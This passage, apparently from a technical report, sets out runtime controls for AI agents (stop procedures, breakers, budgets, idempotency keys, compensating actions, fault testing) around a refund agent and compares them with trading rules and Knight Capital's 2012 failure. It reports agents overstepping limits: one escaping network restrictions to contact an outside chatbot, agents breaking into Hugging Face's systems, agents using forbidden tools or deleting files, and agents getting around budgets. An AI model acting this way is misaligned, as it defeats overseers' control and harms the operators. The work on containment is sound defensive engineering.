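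Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes execution containers, which restrict in advance what an agent can access and do. A container could keep the refund agent out of the payroll files, so that a fault does less damage before anyone stops the agent. It wouldn't stop the agent from issuing a wrong refund through a tool it has permission to use.

### Who may stop the agent, and how quickly

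In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Ordinary security software may not help much. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* notes that an agent that pays a supplier twice uses a valid login, so the payment looks like authorized work.

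An agent can keep running long after a monitor detects a problem. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should stop. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. An agent making 5 calls a second would make 45,000 calls in that time, compared with 175 during Control Room's delay.

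OpenAI already had a rule for such doubts. Since August, staff who receive one of its most severe alerts have had to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure, but an agent making 5 calls a second could make 9,000 calls in those 30 minutes. The September alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply, but the run continued for five times as long as the rule would allow.

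When a company buys software with a built-in agent, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to shut the agent down, a question raised in IT Brew. The retailer should settle this in the contract, which should also list a telephone number that someone answers at night. The model's developer can't always help, because it controls only its own service and not the copies of the model that other companies run.

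At the retailer, who can stop an agent should depend on how much disruption a mistaken stop would cause. Any clerk could be allowed to block the refund tool, because blocking it unnecessarily for an hour would delay only about 17 refunds. Shutting down every agent could interrupt deliveries and customer service, so that decision might need a manager. If nobody is on duty at night, the control layer should block refunds and then call someone.

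The retailer also needs to rehearse the stop. It could have a test copy of the agent refund a dummy order in one-cent pieces, one every two seconds, and then alert the person on duty, who hasn't been told about the test. It should measure the time between the first and last refunds in the payment ledger. If the ledger shows 240 refunds, stopping them took about eight minutes, even if the dashboard showed a different time. Repeating the test at night would show whether the person on call has the right password.

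### Repair by compensating actions

Stopping the agent leaves its mistakes in place and some of its tasks half done. Programmers handle a similar problem with the saga pattern, which comes from database research in the 1980s. A saga is a series of steps, each paired with a compensating action that offsets the step's effect. If the series can't continue, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

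Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a customer's claim to have returned a $15 mug:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the mug as returned | Reopen the return | A confusing entry in the order's history |
| Add the mug to stock | Remove it from stock | An order from someone who bought the missing mug |
| Refund $15 | Ask the customer to pay it back | A $15 loss if the customer refuses |
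| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | A customer who has acted on the first email |

If someone stops the agent after the refund but before the email, the repair is to recover the $15, correct the stock and reopen the return, in that order. If the return is legitimate, it would be better to finish the remaining steps. Both repairs rely on the control layer's record of each step.

A compensating action doesn't undo every effect of the original one. Suppose a shop charges a customer $40 twice and refunds the second charge three days later. The refund corrects the total, but the customer was without the $40 for three days. If a rent payment failed during that time, the refund doesn't cover the bank's fee. Such harm is a good reason to count reversed duplicates as failures, as Li did.

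Some actions have no adequate compensation. A company can't make a stranger forget a customer's medical details, or recover a deleted file that has no backup. Nor could anyone recover the tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away once the recipient had sold them. The company can then only limit the harm, for example by warning the people affected. A well-designed saga puts steps that can't be undone as late as possible, after the steps that might fail.

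Repairs can cause new errors. If the retailer bills a customer for a refund whose outcome is unknown, and the refund never arrived, the customer loses $15. Reconciliation therefore has to come before compensation. Each compensating action also needs its own idempotency key. Restoring the order database from a backup can't replace these steps, because it would erase the clerks' legitimate changes and leave the payment ledger unchanged.

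If an agent fails undetected for ten minutes and issues 300 refunds in that time, a clerk who spends five minutes on each needs 25 hours to review them.

### What to check before a restart

Gulf News warns that problems may continue if a company restarts an agent before it has checked unfinished transactions, corrected records and found out whether scheduled work is still active. For the refund agent, staff should confirm that:

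1. they have reproduced the fault in a test, and the fix prevents it
2. no sub-agent, queue or scheduled task from the faulty run is still active
3. every refund since the fault began matches the ledger, or its amount remains reserved in the budget
4. the agent has new credentials, if someone could have copied the old ones
5. the new session contains the current records but not the message that caused the fault

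The last check matters because restoring an old conversation can bring back the cause of the problem. If a customer's message manipulated the agent, the same message could manipulate it again.

About 200 cases will be waiting after a 12-hour stop at the average arrival rate, and clerks may already have handled some of them. If the agent worked through them all at once, it would issue duplicates or set off the velocity alarm. The retailer should release the cases gradually, have the agent reread each order before acting on it, and have a clerk approve the first refunds.

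After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. It resumed work in stages. On August 18, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing while the largest planned runs remained on hold.

### Steering the agent instead

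Stopping an agent also stops its useful work. The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be a last resort, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. A sudden stop may leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished, and employees may bypass controls that interrupt work too readily.

Check Point says software should immediately stop an agent that an attacker has taken over, because a person can't react fast enough. It considers another problem more common, in which an agent meets an obstacle to its task and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files to get past it. Check Point would steer such an agent by comparing each planned action with the original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering the agent a safe way to continue.

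In Check Point's experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did with no protection. ETN gives no figures, and Check Point ran the tests in a research environment, not on a commercial product. The airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues offers some independent support. Agents did better on tasks where a gate refused an action and gave a reason, though the refusal alone may explain much of that gain.

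Steering depends on recognizing the bad action. A second $40 refund on order 81 fits the task of handling refunds, so comparing it with the task wouldn't reveal the duplicate. The agent may also ignore the suggestion and look for a way around the block.

If the retailer understands a fault, it can steer the agent; otherwise, it can stop the agent. If the agent requests a $300 refund, the control layer can refuse it and offer to send the case to a clerk. If the agent then tries two $150 refunds, the control layer should suspend that conversation and pass it directly to the clerk. If several copies of the agent start doing this at once, the clerk should block the refund tool and find out why.

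## Running the controls together

A customer returns a $180 coffee machine, and the refund agent requests a refund on order 93. The amount is under the $200 limit, so the control layer takes the request through eight steps:

| Step | What the control layer finds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaker | Payment service's breaker is closed, with one recent failure | Nothing |
| 2. Velocity | 14 refunds in the past hour, $2,600 in the dollar bucket | Count rises to 15, bucket falls to $2,420 |
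| 3. Budget | $11,200 settled of $25,000 | Reserves $180 |
| 4. State read | Return received, $180 paid, $0 refunded | Nothing |
| 5. Conditional write | The same facts still hold | Marks the order pending, saves the request and key K9, then sends $180 with K9 |
| 6. Result check | Refund number, $180, original card | Records a success for the breaker |
| 7. Settlement | Payment confirmed | Moves $180 from reserved to settled, marks the order refunded |
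| 8. Log | Entry opened in step 5 | Adds the result and closes the entry |

### Why the state read comes late

The breaker, velocity and budget checks use the control layer's own records, so they can refuse a call before it reaches another system. The breaker check runs before the budget check so that no money is reserved for a call the breaker blocks.

The state check comes after the circuit breaker and velocity monitor because the state can change at any time after it is read. Suppose the velocity monitor holds a refund for a clerk, who takes an hour to approve it. If other people change an order every ten hours on average, the order has a 9.5% chance of changing during the wait. The control layer should therefore read the order after the approval, right before the write.

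Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often writes are unsafe when the read and write are separate steps. They ran 16 kinds of infrastructure change on a real database while another program altered the same records. When the alteration always landed between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Conditional writes, which combine the check and the write in one step, produced no unsafe writes. When alterations came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2%, because the gap between check and write was short. Reading just before the write therefore removes most of the risk, and a conditional write removes the rest.

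The write also needs the right condition. Of 1,600 harmless changes, a version check blocked 80%, while a check of only the relevant facts blocked none. But someone has to list those facts, and all five hazards that the researchers deliberately left off the list got through. For example, the customer's bank may already have reversed the $180 charge, and the retailer may record such disputes in a separate table. Querying that table inside the write isn't always enough. In a similar test, this failed in all 100 trials in which the two changes overlapped, but it worked in all 100 when both programs had to lock the same record first.

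Permission can also change while the order stays the same. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested LangChain approval workflows in which the approval became invalid before the action ran. A check at the moment of the write refused 28 writes that the unmodified software carried out, and such checks added less than a millisecond on average. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments, so an agent can't use it for a different action, and gives it an expiry time.

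If a late step refuses the refund, the control layer must undo the earlier ones. It releases the $180 reservation and refills the dollar bucket, but still counts the refused call. If this refund was to be a half-open breaker's only test, the control layer must also free the test slot, or the breaker will wait forever for a result.

The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues found that small open models tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

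### The same refund with a timeout

Now suppose the control layer sends the $180 at 14:00:00 and the connection times out 30 seconds later. Each control treats the event differently:

| Control | What it records | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker | A second recent failure | Stays closed, and would open at the fifth |
| Velocity | One extra call, no extra refund | Leaves the refund count at 15 |
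| Budget | $180 still reserved | Keeps the money unavailable |
| State check | Order 93 still pending | Refuses any other refund on the order |
| Key record | K9, outcome unknown | Resends the saved request with K9 |
| Log | Time sent and time of the timeout | Passes the case to reconciliation if retries don't settle it |

The control layer reports to the agent that the outcome is unknown and under review. At 14:00:32 the control layer resends the request, and the payment service returns the stored result of a refund it made at 14:00:01. The trace then continues from the result check.

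Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what each of these records contributes by replaying 96 saved model responses through several versions of a control layer while injecting ten kinds of fault. When the software crashed after an action or a request arrived twice, the simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full version, with keys, a ledger and reconciliation, never repeated it. With reconciliation turned off, the keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the software crashed after an action, the control layer could not determine whether the action had happened.

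The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Even on the slower of two test machines, it handled three per second, far more than the retailer needs.

### What changes when only the tools change

The difference in a case like this could still come from the agent rather than its tools. Wang (2026) tested this in *Callability Is Not Operability* by changing only the tool interface. Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can send it a valid request, and operable if the agent can also determine how to continue safely when something goes wrong.

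Each comparison paired runs with the same task, starting data, fault, agent program and model. Wang used Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six kinds of task, with these combined results:

| Change to the interface | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Show relevant tools instead of the whole catalog | 4,013 fewer tokens | 1,976 to 6,231 |
| Let the agent resume an interrupted call | Recovery up 100 points | 100 to 100 |
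| Store the call's progress outside the running program | Recovery up 100 points | 100 to 100 |
| Identify each action so that a retry can't repeat it | Duplicates down 56.9 points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Check current state and permission at the write | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| Let the agent verify the final result | False final reports down 27.8 points | 18.1 to 37.5 |

In the seventh comparison, agents given the shorter tool list found the right tool about as often as agents given the longer one. Each comparison had 72 pairs, except the one on final reports, which had 144. In a repeat with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

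The design almost guaranteed the two 100-point gains, because an agent can't resume a call if its interface has no way to do so. The other effects are more informative, but Wang caused every fault deliberately, so the results don't show how often a retailer would benefit.

Verification reduced false reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported uncertain results cautiously. A better model can therefore replace some of what the interface provides, but not when two situations look identical after a timeout and need opposite actions, as in Li's proof.

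### Where the controls interfere with each other

**Hidden retries.** A breaker outside the client software counts only the final result of the client's automatic retries. AWS's *Retries* describes a toolkit in which every client retries automatically. Strands Agents, an agent framework, tries a model call up to six times if the provider throttles it, waiting up to 124 seconds in total. If the payment service fails half of all requests at random, only 12.5% of calls fail when the client tries up to three times, and 1.6% when it tries up to six, so a breaker set to open at a 50% failure rate stays closed.

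Microsoft recommends sending each attempt through the breaker and ending the retries when the breaker indicates a lasting fault. Every attempt at the same payment also needs the same idempotency key, since Li found that hidden retries without keys cause duplicates.

A breaker can open halfway through a task. If the email tool's breaker opens after the agent has refunded the $180, the customer has the money but hasn't been told about it. The control layer can save the email and send it later, an approach Microsoft describes as keeping a journal of failed requests. A saved refund is riskier to replay because a clerk may have paid it in the meantime, so it has to go through all eight steps again. The control layer should also check the breakers for every essential tool before the task begins, so that the agent doesn't restock the coffee machine when it can't issue the refund.

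**Half-open tests.** A breaker's test should be harmless to repeat, and according to Microsoft's retry guidance, a repeated operation is inherently safe only if it is idempotent. The $180 refund in doubt is a good test for the payment service because the retailer already wants to resend it and K9 prevents a second payment. However, a service that stores errors may keep returning the old error after it has recovered, which would hold the breaker open. A ledger lookup avoids that problem, but it may succeed while payments still fail. The retailer could use the lookup when a resend returns the same stored error, then allow one new refund with its own key.

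**Releasing a reservation too early can cause overspending.** *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two workers may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one but gets no reply, so the software declares A dead and releases A's reserved allowance. B spends that too, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two.

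Stopping a worker is therefore no reason to release the money reserved for it. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reserved amount.

The retailer's ten agents need one shared budget counter, but agents that lose contact with it can't check what the others have spent. Zhu and Wang prove that disconnected agents can safely keep working only if each has its own allowance. The retailer could set aside $200 of the daily budget for each agent. If the counter then failed, each agent could still make one $180 refund, and together they could spend at most $2,000.

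### When a control loses its own data

Such allowances soften the choice between failing open and failing closed. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) makes that choice by risk. If its checking service times out, it blocks high-risk actions, while lower-risk ones may continue with logging and an alert. The refund agent could follow the same principle:

| Data store that fails | Order lookups | Refunds |
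|---|---|---|
| Breaker history | Allow | Treat the breaker as half-open and send one at a time |
| Velocity counts | Allow up to a fixed limit per agent | Use the agent's own allowance, then block |
| Budget totals | Allow | Use the agent's own allowance, then block |
| Order database | Return an error | Block |
| Key records | Allow | Block, because a retry might have no key |
| Log | Allow briefly and store entries locally | Block |

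When controls fail closed, an outage in any data store they need delays refunds. If each of the six stores is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is down 0.6% of the time. That is about 4.3 hours a month, which would delay up to 72 refunds at the agent's average pace. The retailer could keep the counts, budget and keys in one database. This would mean fewer outages and let a single step update all three, but a fault in that database would disable three controls.

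A data store can also fail after the money has been sent. Xu's full version wrote its evidence after each action and did not mark the action complete without it. When Xu injected faults into that storage, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The control layer should confirm that the log works before it sends a refund. If the log fails afterwards, the order has to stay pending until someone checks the ledger.

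### Who may change a threshold

A limit protects the retailer only if the agent can't raise it. An agent blocked at $25,000 could raise the limit to finish its task, or a customer could persuade it to. In Zhu and Wang's design, the agent can propose work but can't create budget, settle a payment or return money to the budget. Santos-Grueiro's design similarly prevents the agent from issuing the evidence that authorizes its own action.

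The retailer also has to close indirect routes around its limits. An agent that can reset a breaker, start a new copy of itself with a fresh budget or mark a payment as failed can get around a limit without editing it. A coding agent may have access to the files that store the limits. Bugs can open other routes. *Concordat* (2026), a programming toolkit for agents, once accepted negative amounts when an agent shared its budget. An agent with $100 could give a helper minus $50 and end up with $150.

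At the retailer, the finance team could own the refund limits and engineers could own the breaker settings. Anyone on duty could lower a limit, but raising one would need a second person's approval and an expiry date. The log should record the old value, the new value and the reason. Microsoft recommends a manual override for breakers. The override should follow the same rules, because forcing a breaker closed removes a protection.

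A higher limit may also call for stronger controls elsewhere. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents that help run networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes. It proposes a written contract for each level of autonomy, specifying the tools, checks, budgets, rollback duties and audit requirements for that level.

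### Testing by breaking things

Most of these conflicts appear only when something fails, so the retailer has to cause failures in a test environment. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, provide a tool for this. It records an agent's real tool responses, then reruns the task with one of 12 kinds of fault. The developer can turn on a fix and repeat the same fault to find out whether the fix works. For the refund agent, the tests should include at least these:

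| Fault to inject | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Request lost before payment | One refund, after a retry |
| Reply lost after payment | One refund, with the same key |
| Clerk refunds the order between the read and the write | Refusal that includes the current order |
| Success message with the wrong amount | An alert, with the order still pending |
| Control layer crashes after payment | One refund, with its reservation intact after the restart |
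| Budget database offline | Refunds stop at the agents' own allowances |
| One valid refund every two seconds | Approval queue, then a block |

How long a fault lasts matters too. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, short ones that clear by themselves, and intermittent ones that come and go in bursts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout works half the time, while a retry after a permission error never does. A test that used only timeouts would overstate how well retrying works.

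The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two faults that depended on the agent calling a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Counting the remaining trials as successes would have overstated the agents' resilience. The tester also needs to know what the agent could observe after the fault (*SSCBench*, 2026), because ignoring a correct balance is a different problem from never receiving it.

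The result should come from the ledger, since an agent can fail without raising an error. In Mazumder and Lia's tests of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong tool results.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, define two useful measures:

harm prevented = unsafe calls blocked ÷ unsafe calls injected

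legitimate work blocked = legitimate calls refused ÷ all legitimate calls.

The retailer should also measure the delay for a typical refund and for the slowest 5%. In 225 runs of scripted tool calls, Sigdel and Baral found that adding argument rules and budgets raised the share of harm prevented from zero to 59.7%. The strictest settings, which added approvals, raised it to 68.1%, but that further gain could be due to chance. Both settings blocked 6.7% of legitimate calls, yet task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3% with argument rules and budgets, and to 6.7% with approvals as well. One refused call can make a whole task fail, so the retailer needs to count completed tasks as well as blocked calls. The benchmark also corrupted 20% of eligible calls, so some tasks probably failed because a control correctly blocked one of their steps.

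### Setting thresholds from recorded traffic

Default thresholds can be useless for a particular agent. The defaults that Microsoft (2025) lists require at least 100 calls within 30 seconds before the breaker can open. The refund agent averages 17 calls an hour, and even a runaway agent making one every two seconds would make only 15 in 30 seconds.

The retailer can instead replay several weeks of recorded refunds against a range of thresholds, then inject faults into the same recordings. For example, it might consider raising the threshold for requiring a clerk's approval from 20 refunds an hour to 30. If normal refunds come at a steady average pace, this would reduce interruptions of normal work from about four a day to one every few weeks, but a runaway agent could make ten more refunds, worth $450 in total. That is a good trade for a runaway agent, though a slower fault might never reach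 30 refunds an hour.

The retailer should then test the chosen threshold on different weeks, including a busy one, because a threshold can fit one month's traffic by luck. Recordings, like shadow mode, can't show how the agent would react to a refusal, so the retailer still needs live tests.

### Which failures the controls cover

In this matrix, "stops" means that a control prevents the failure, "limits" that it caps the loss, and "finds" that it reveals the failure afterwards. It assumes that each control works and has the right data:

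| Failure | Call limit | Breaker | Budget | Velocity | State check | Key | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $240 refund | Stops | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Endless retries against a dead service | – | Stops | – | Limits | – | – | – |
| Runaway agent making valid refunds | – | – | Limits | Limits | – | – | – |
| Refund that a clerk has already paid | – | – | – | – | Stops | – | Finds |
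| Agent repeats a request after a lost reply | – | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Finds |
| Network delivers a payment request twice | – | – | – | – | – | Stops | Finds |
| Fifty $150 refunds to one thief's card | – | – | Limits | Limits | – | – | – |
| Valid refund that is the wrong decision | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The call limit is enough for a $240 refund, but only an idempotency key prevents damage when a request is delivered twice. If a reply is lost, the pending order blocks a new request, and the key makes resending the original harmless. This overlap helps less if both controls depend on the same data.

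No control in the matrix catches a bad judgment. Suppose the customer broke the coffee machine and the agent accepted a claim that it arrived damaged. The return is real, the amount is correct, and the ledger matches the log. If 5% of the agent's refunds are wrong in this way, the retailer loses about $900 a day and no alarm goes off.

A clerk could review 20 random refunds a day in about 40 minutes. If 5% of refunds are bad, a day's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. If 1% are bad, the chance is 18%, so the clerk would typically need several days to find one.

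## How automated trading regulates the same failures

Stockbrokers were using software to place orders without a person approving each one long before companies gave payment tools to language models. Regulators in the US and the EU require brokers to have many of the controls that the retailer is free to leave out. A failure in 2012 is a good test of these controls, because the broker had several of them and none could stop its software.

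### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old feature of the router called Power Peg. A counter stopped the feature once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

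In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting for turning on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

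That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, or about 19,000 for each customer order. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have missed the problem, just as the $200 limit misses a runaway refund agent.

The router, SMARS, also lacked the information that the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this but didn't pass it on. As an example of a missing control, the SEC cited a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those entering it. Knight's other checks on erroneous orders came before the router, so they couldn't catch orders that the router itself created.

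Nothing stopped the router automatically either. The unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since it already had them for some of one trading group's strategies.

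Knight's staff could have caught the error before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

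Knight also had an earlier warning. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so this account is the regulator's version of events.

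### What the US rule requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) for brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Three of its paragraphs correspond closely to controls for agents:

- Paragraph (c)(1)(i) requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the whole firm. This is a budget.
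- Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) covers orders whose price or size is wrong, individually "or over a short period of time, or that indicate duplicative orders". It combines a limit on each call, velocity monitoring and a check for repeats.
- Paragraph (e) requires a review at least once a year and a certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but lets each broker set the thresholds. Firms of different sizes can therefore choose suitable limits, but a firm can also persuade itself that weak controls are enough. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for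 the chief executive's certificate. It also refers firms to FINRA's 2015 guidance on supervising algorithmic trading.

### What the EU rule requires

The EU's technical standard is more specific. These are the main controls in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017):

| Control | Article | Wording | Closest control for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill function | 12(1) | "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders" | Cancel queued refunds |
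| Order limit | 15(1)(b) | "prevent orders with an uncommonly large order value from entering the order book" | $200 limit |
| Message limit | 15(1)(d) | "prevent sending an excessive number of messages to order books" | Velocity limit on all calls |
| Orders in progress | 15(2) | "immediately include all orders sent to a trading venue" in the limits | Budget reservation |
| Throttle on repeated executions | 15(3) | "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member" | Limit that only a person can reset |
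| Real-time monitoring | 16(5) | "Real-time alerts shall be generated within five seconds after the relevant event" | Velocity alarm |
| Reconciliation | 17(3) | "reconcile its own electronic trading logs" with outside records | Comparison with the payment ledger |

The throttle is stricter than a token bucket, which refills by itself. If the retailer disabled its agent after every 100 refunds, a clerk would have to turn it back on about four times on a normal day. A runaway agent could issue at most 100 refunds, worth about $4,500, before the throttle stopped it. The benefit depends on the clerk checking the refunds before turning the agent back on.

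The kill function only cancels unexecuted orders, so it couldn't have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades or stopped the router from sending new orders. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm, and Article 12(3) requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm sent each order. A retailer whose agents share one login would not meet that identification requirement.

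Article 16(2) requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm. Article 10 requires firms to test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the delays in Knight's monitor.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains how firms should apply these limits. ESMA distinguishes a soft block, which a trader can override after a warning, from a hard block, which the trader can't override. Traders shouldn't be able to evade a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, as with splitting a $300 refund into two of $150. To prevent loops, ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the original order, a check that would have caught Knight's error.

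Such rules don't guarantee good controls. ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

### Halts for a stock or a whole market

Exchanges have their own circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices move too far. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which sets EU rules for exchanges, lists these circuit breakers separately from each member's duty to operate its own kill function.

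In the US, the whole stock market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the day. A separate system sets a price band around each stock's recent average, typically 5% either way for large companies, and pauses trading in that stock for five minutes if its price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

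A halt responds to price moves, whoever caused them, and ends after a fixed time even if the cause remains. It protects other traders more than it protects the firm at fault. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got much worse prices. Pausing one of those stocks would have protected people trading it, but Knight's router could have kept trading the other 153 stocks. Stopping the router required a control on Knight's own orders.

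Economists disagree about whether halts calm markets. A pause gives traders time to check the news and find buyers, but a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, which is known as the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz (*Trading Strategies During Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, 2004) found signs of it in New York in October 1997, when traders sped up their trading as a halt approached. Hui Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2024) built a mathematical model in which a halt rule increases volatility and makes prices more likely to reach the threshold.

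China's experience in January 2016 fits that prediction. A new rule there paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two days that week, prices fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell.

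The US thresholds are further apart. They triggered four market-wide halts in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to calm trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. The evidence suggests that badly spaced thresholds can worsen a panic, but it remains unclear whether well-spaced ones help.

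The magnet effect depends on traders knowing the threshold. The retailer can avoid most of it by not telling customers how many refunds remain before a clerk has to approve them.

### How far the comparison holds

Trading is easier to control than most enterprise work because every order has the same basic fields: what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much and at what price. One program can therefore check every order. The refund agent, however, also sends emails and edits customer notes, and a check on refund amounts can't detect a customer's medical details in an email.

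Each exchange also has one authoritative record of the trades made there, so the EU can require firms to reconcile their own records with it in real time when the exchange supplies the information in real time. The facts about a single refund may be spread across several systems, which can disagree temporarily even when nobody has made a mistake.

The biggest difference is in measuring exposure. A broker can multiply each position by its price and add the results, ignoring whether a position is long or short:

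gross exposure = sum of |shares held| × price.

For Knight, this gives $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion, and one threshold could have covered all 154 stocks. If an agent has refunded $5,000, emailed 300 customers and deleted 40 records, there is no natural way to add these up. The retailer could assign points to each action, but the total would depend on its guess about how many dollars a deleted record is worth. A separate limit for each kind of action makes more sense, though an agent could then cause moderate harm in several ways without reaching any limit.

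Knight could sell its unwanted shares at a loss, but some of an enterprise agent's mistakes can't be reversed at all.

The retailer's job is easier in one respect, because its runaway refund agent acts slowly enough for a person to prevent much of the loss. At Knight's average rate, an alert that took five seconds would have arrived after about 7,400 trades. The refund agent makes two or three refunds in five seconds and 1,350, worth about $61,000, in 45 minutes.

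ESMA recommends making traders re-enter an order to override a soft block's warning, which gives them a moment to notice a mistake. An agent may re-enter a refund without checking it, so a clerk should have to respond to the warning instead.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

Regulators have mostly said that the existing rules still apply. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), FINRA executive Ruppert described the kinds of agents that member firms were exploring, including agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades. Ruppert warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their decisions may be hard to trace. The article creates no new requirements and doesn't mention Rule 15c3-5. FINRA's chief information officer repeated in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

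In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA goes further and asks firms to consider the risks of signals from generative AI when they design pre-trade controls, though it acknowledges that the EU's trading rules don't specifically address AI. Its definition of algorithmic trading includes software that chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. A language model that makes those choices would seem to qualify. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The briefing isn't binding, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

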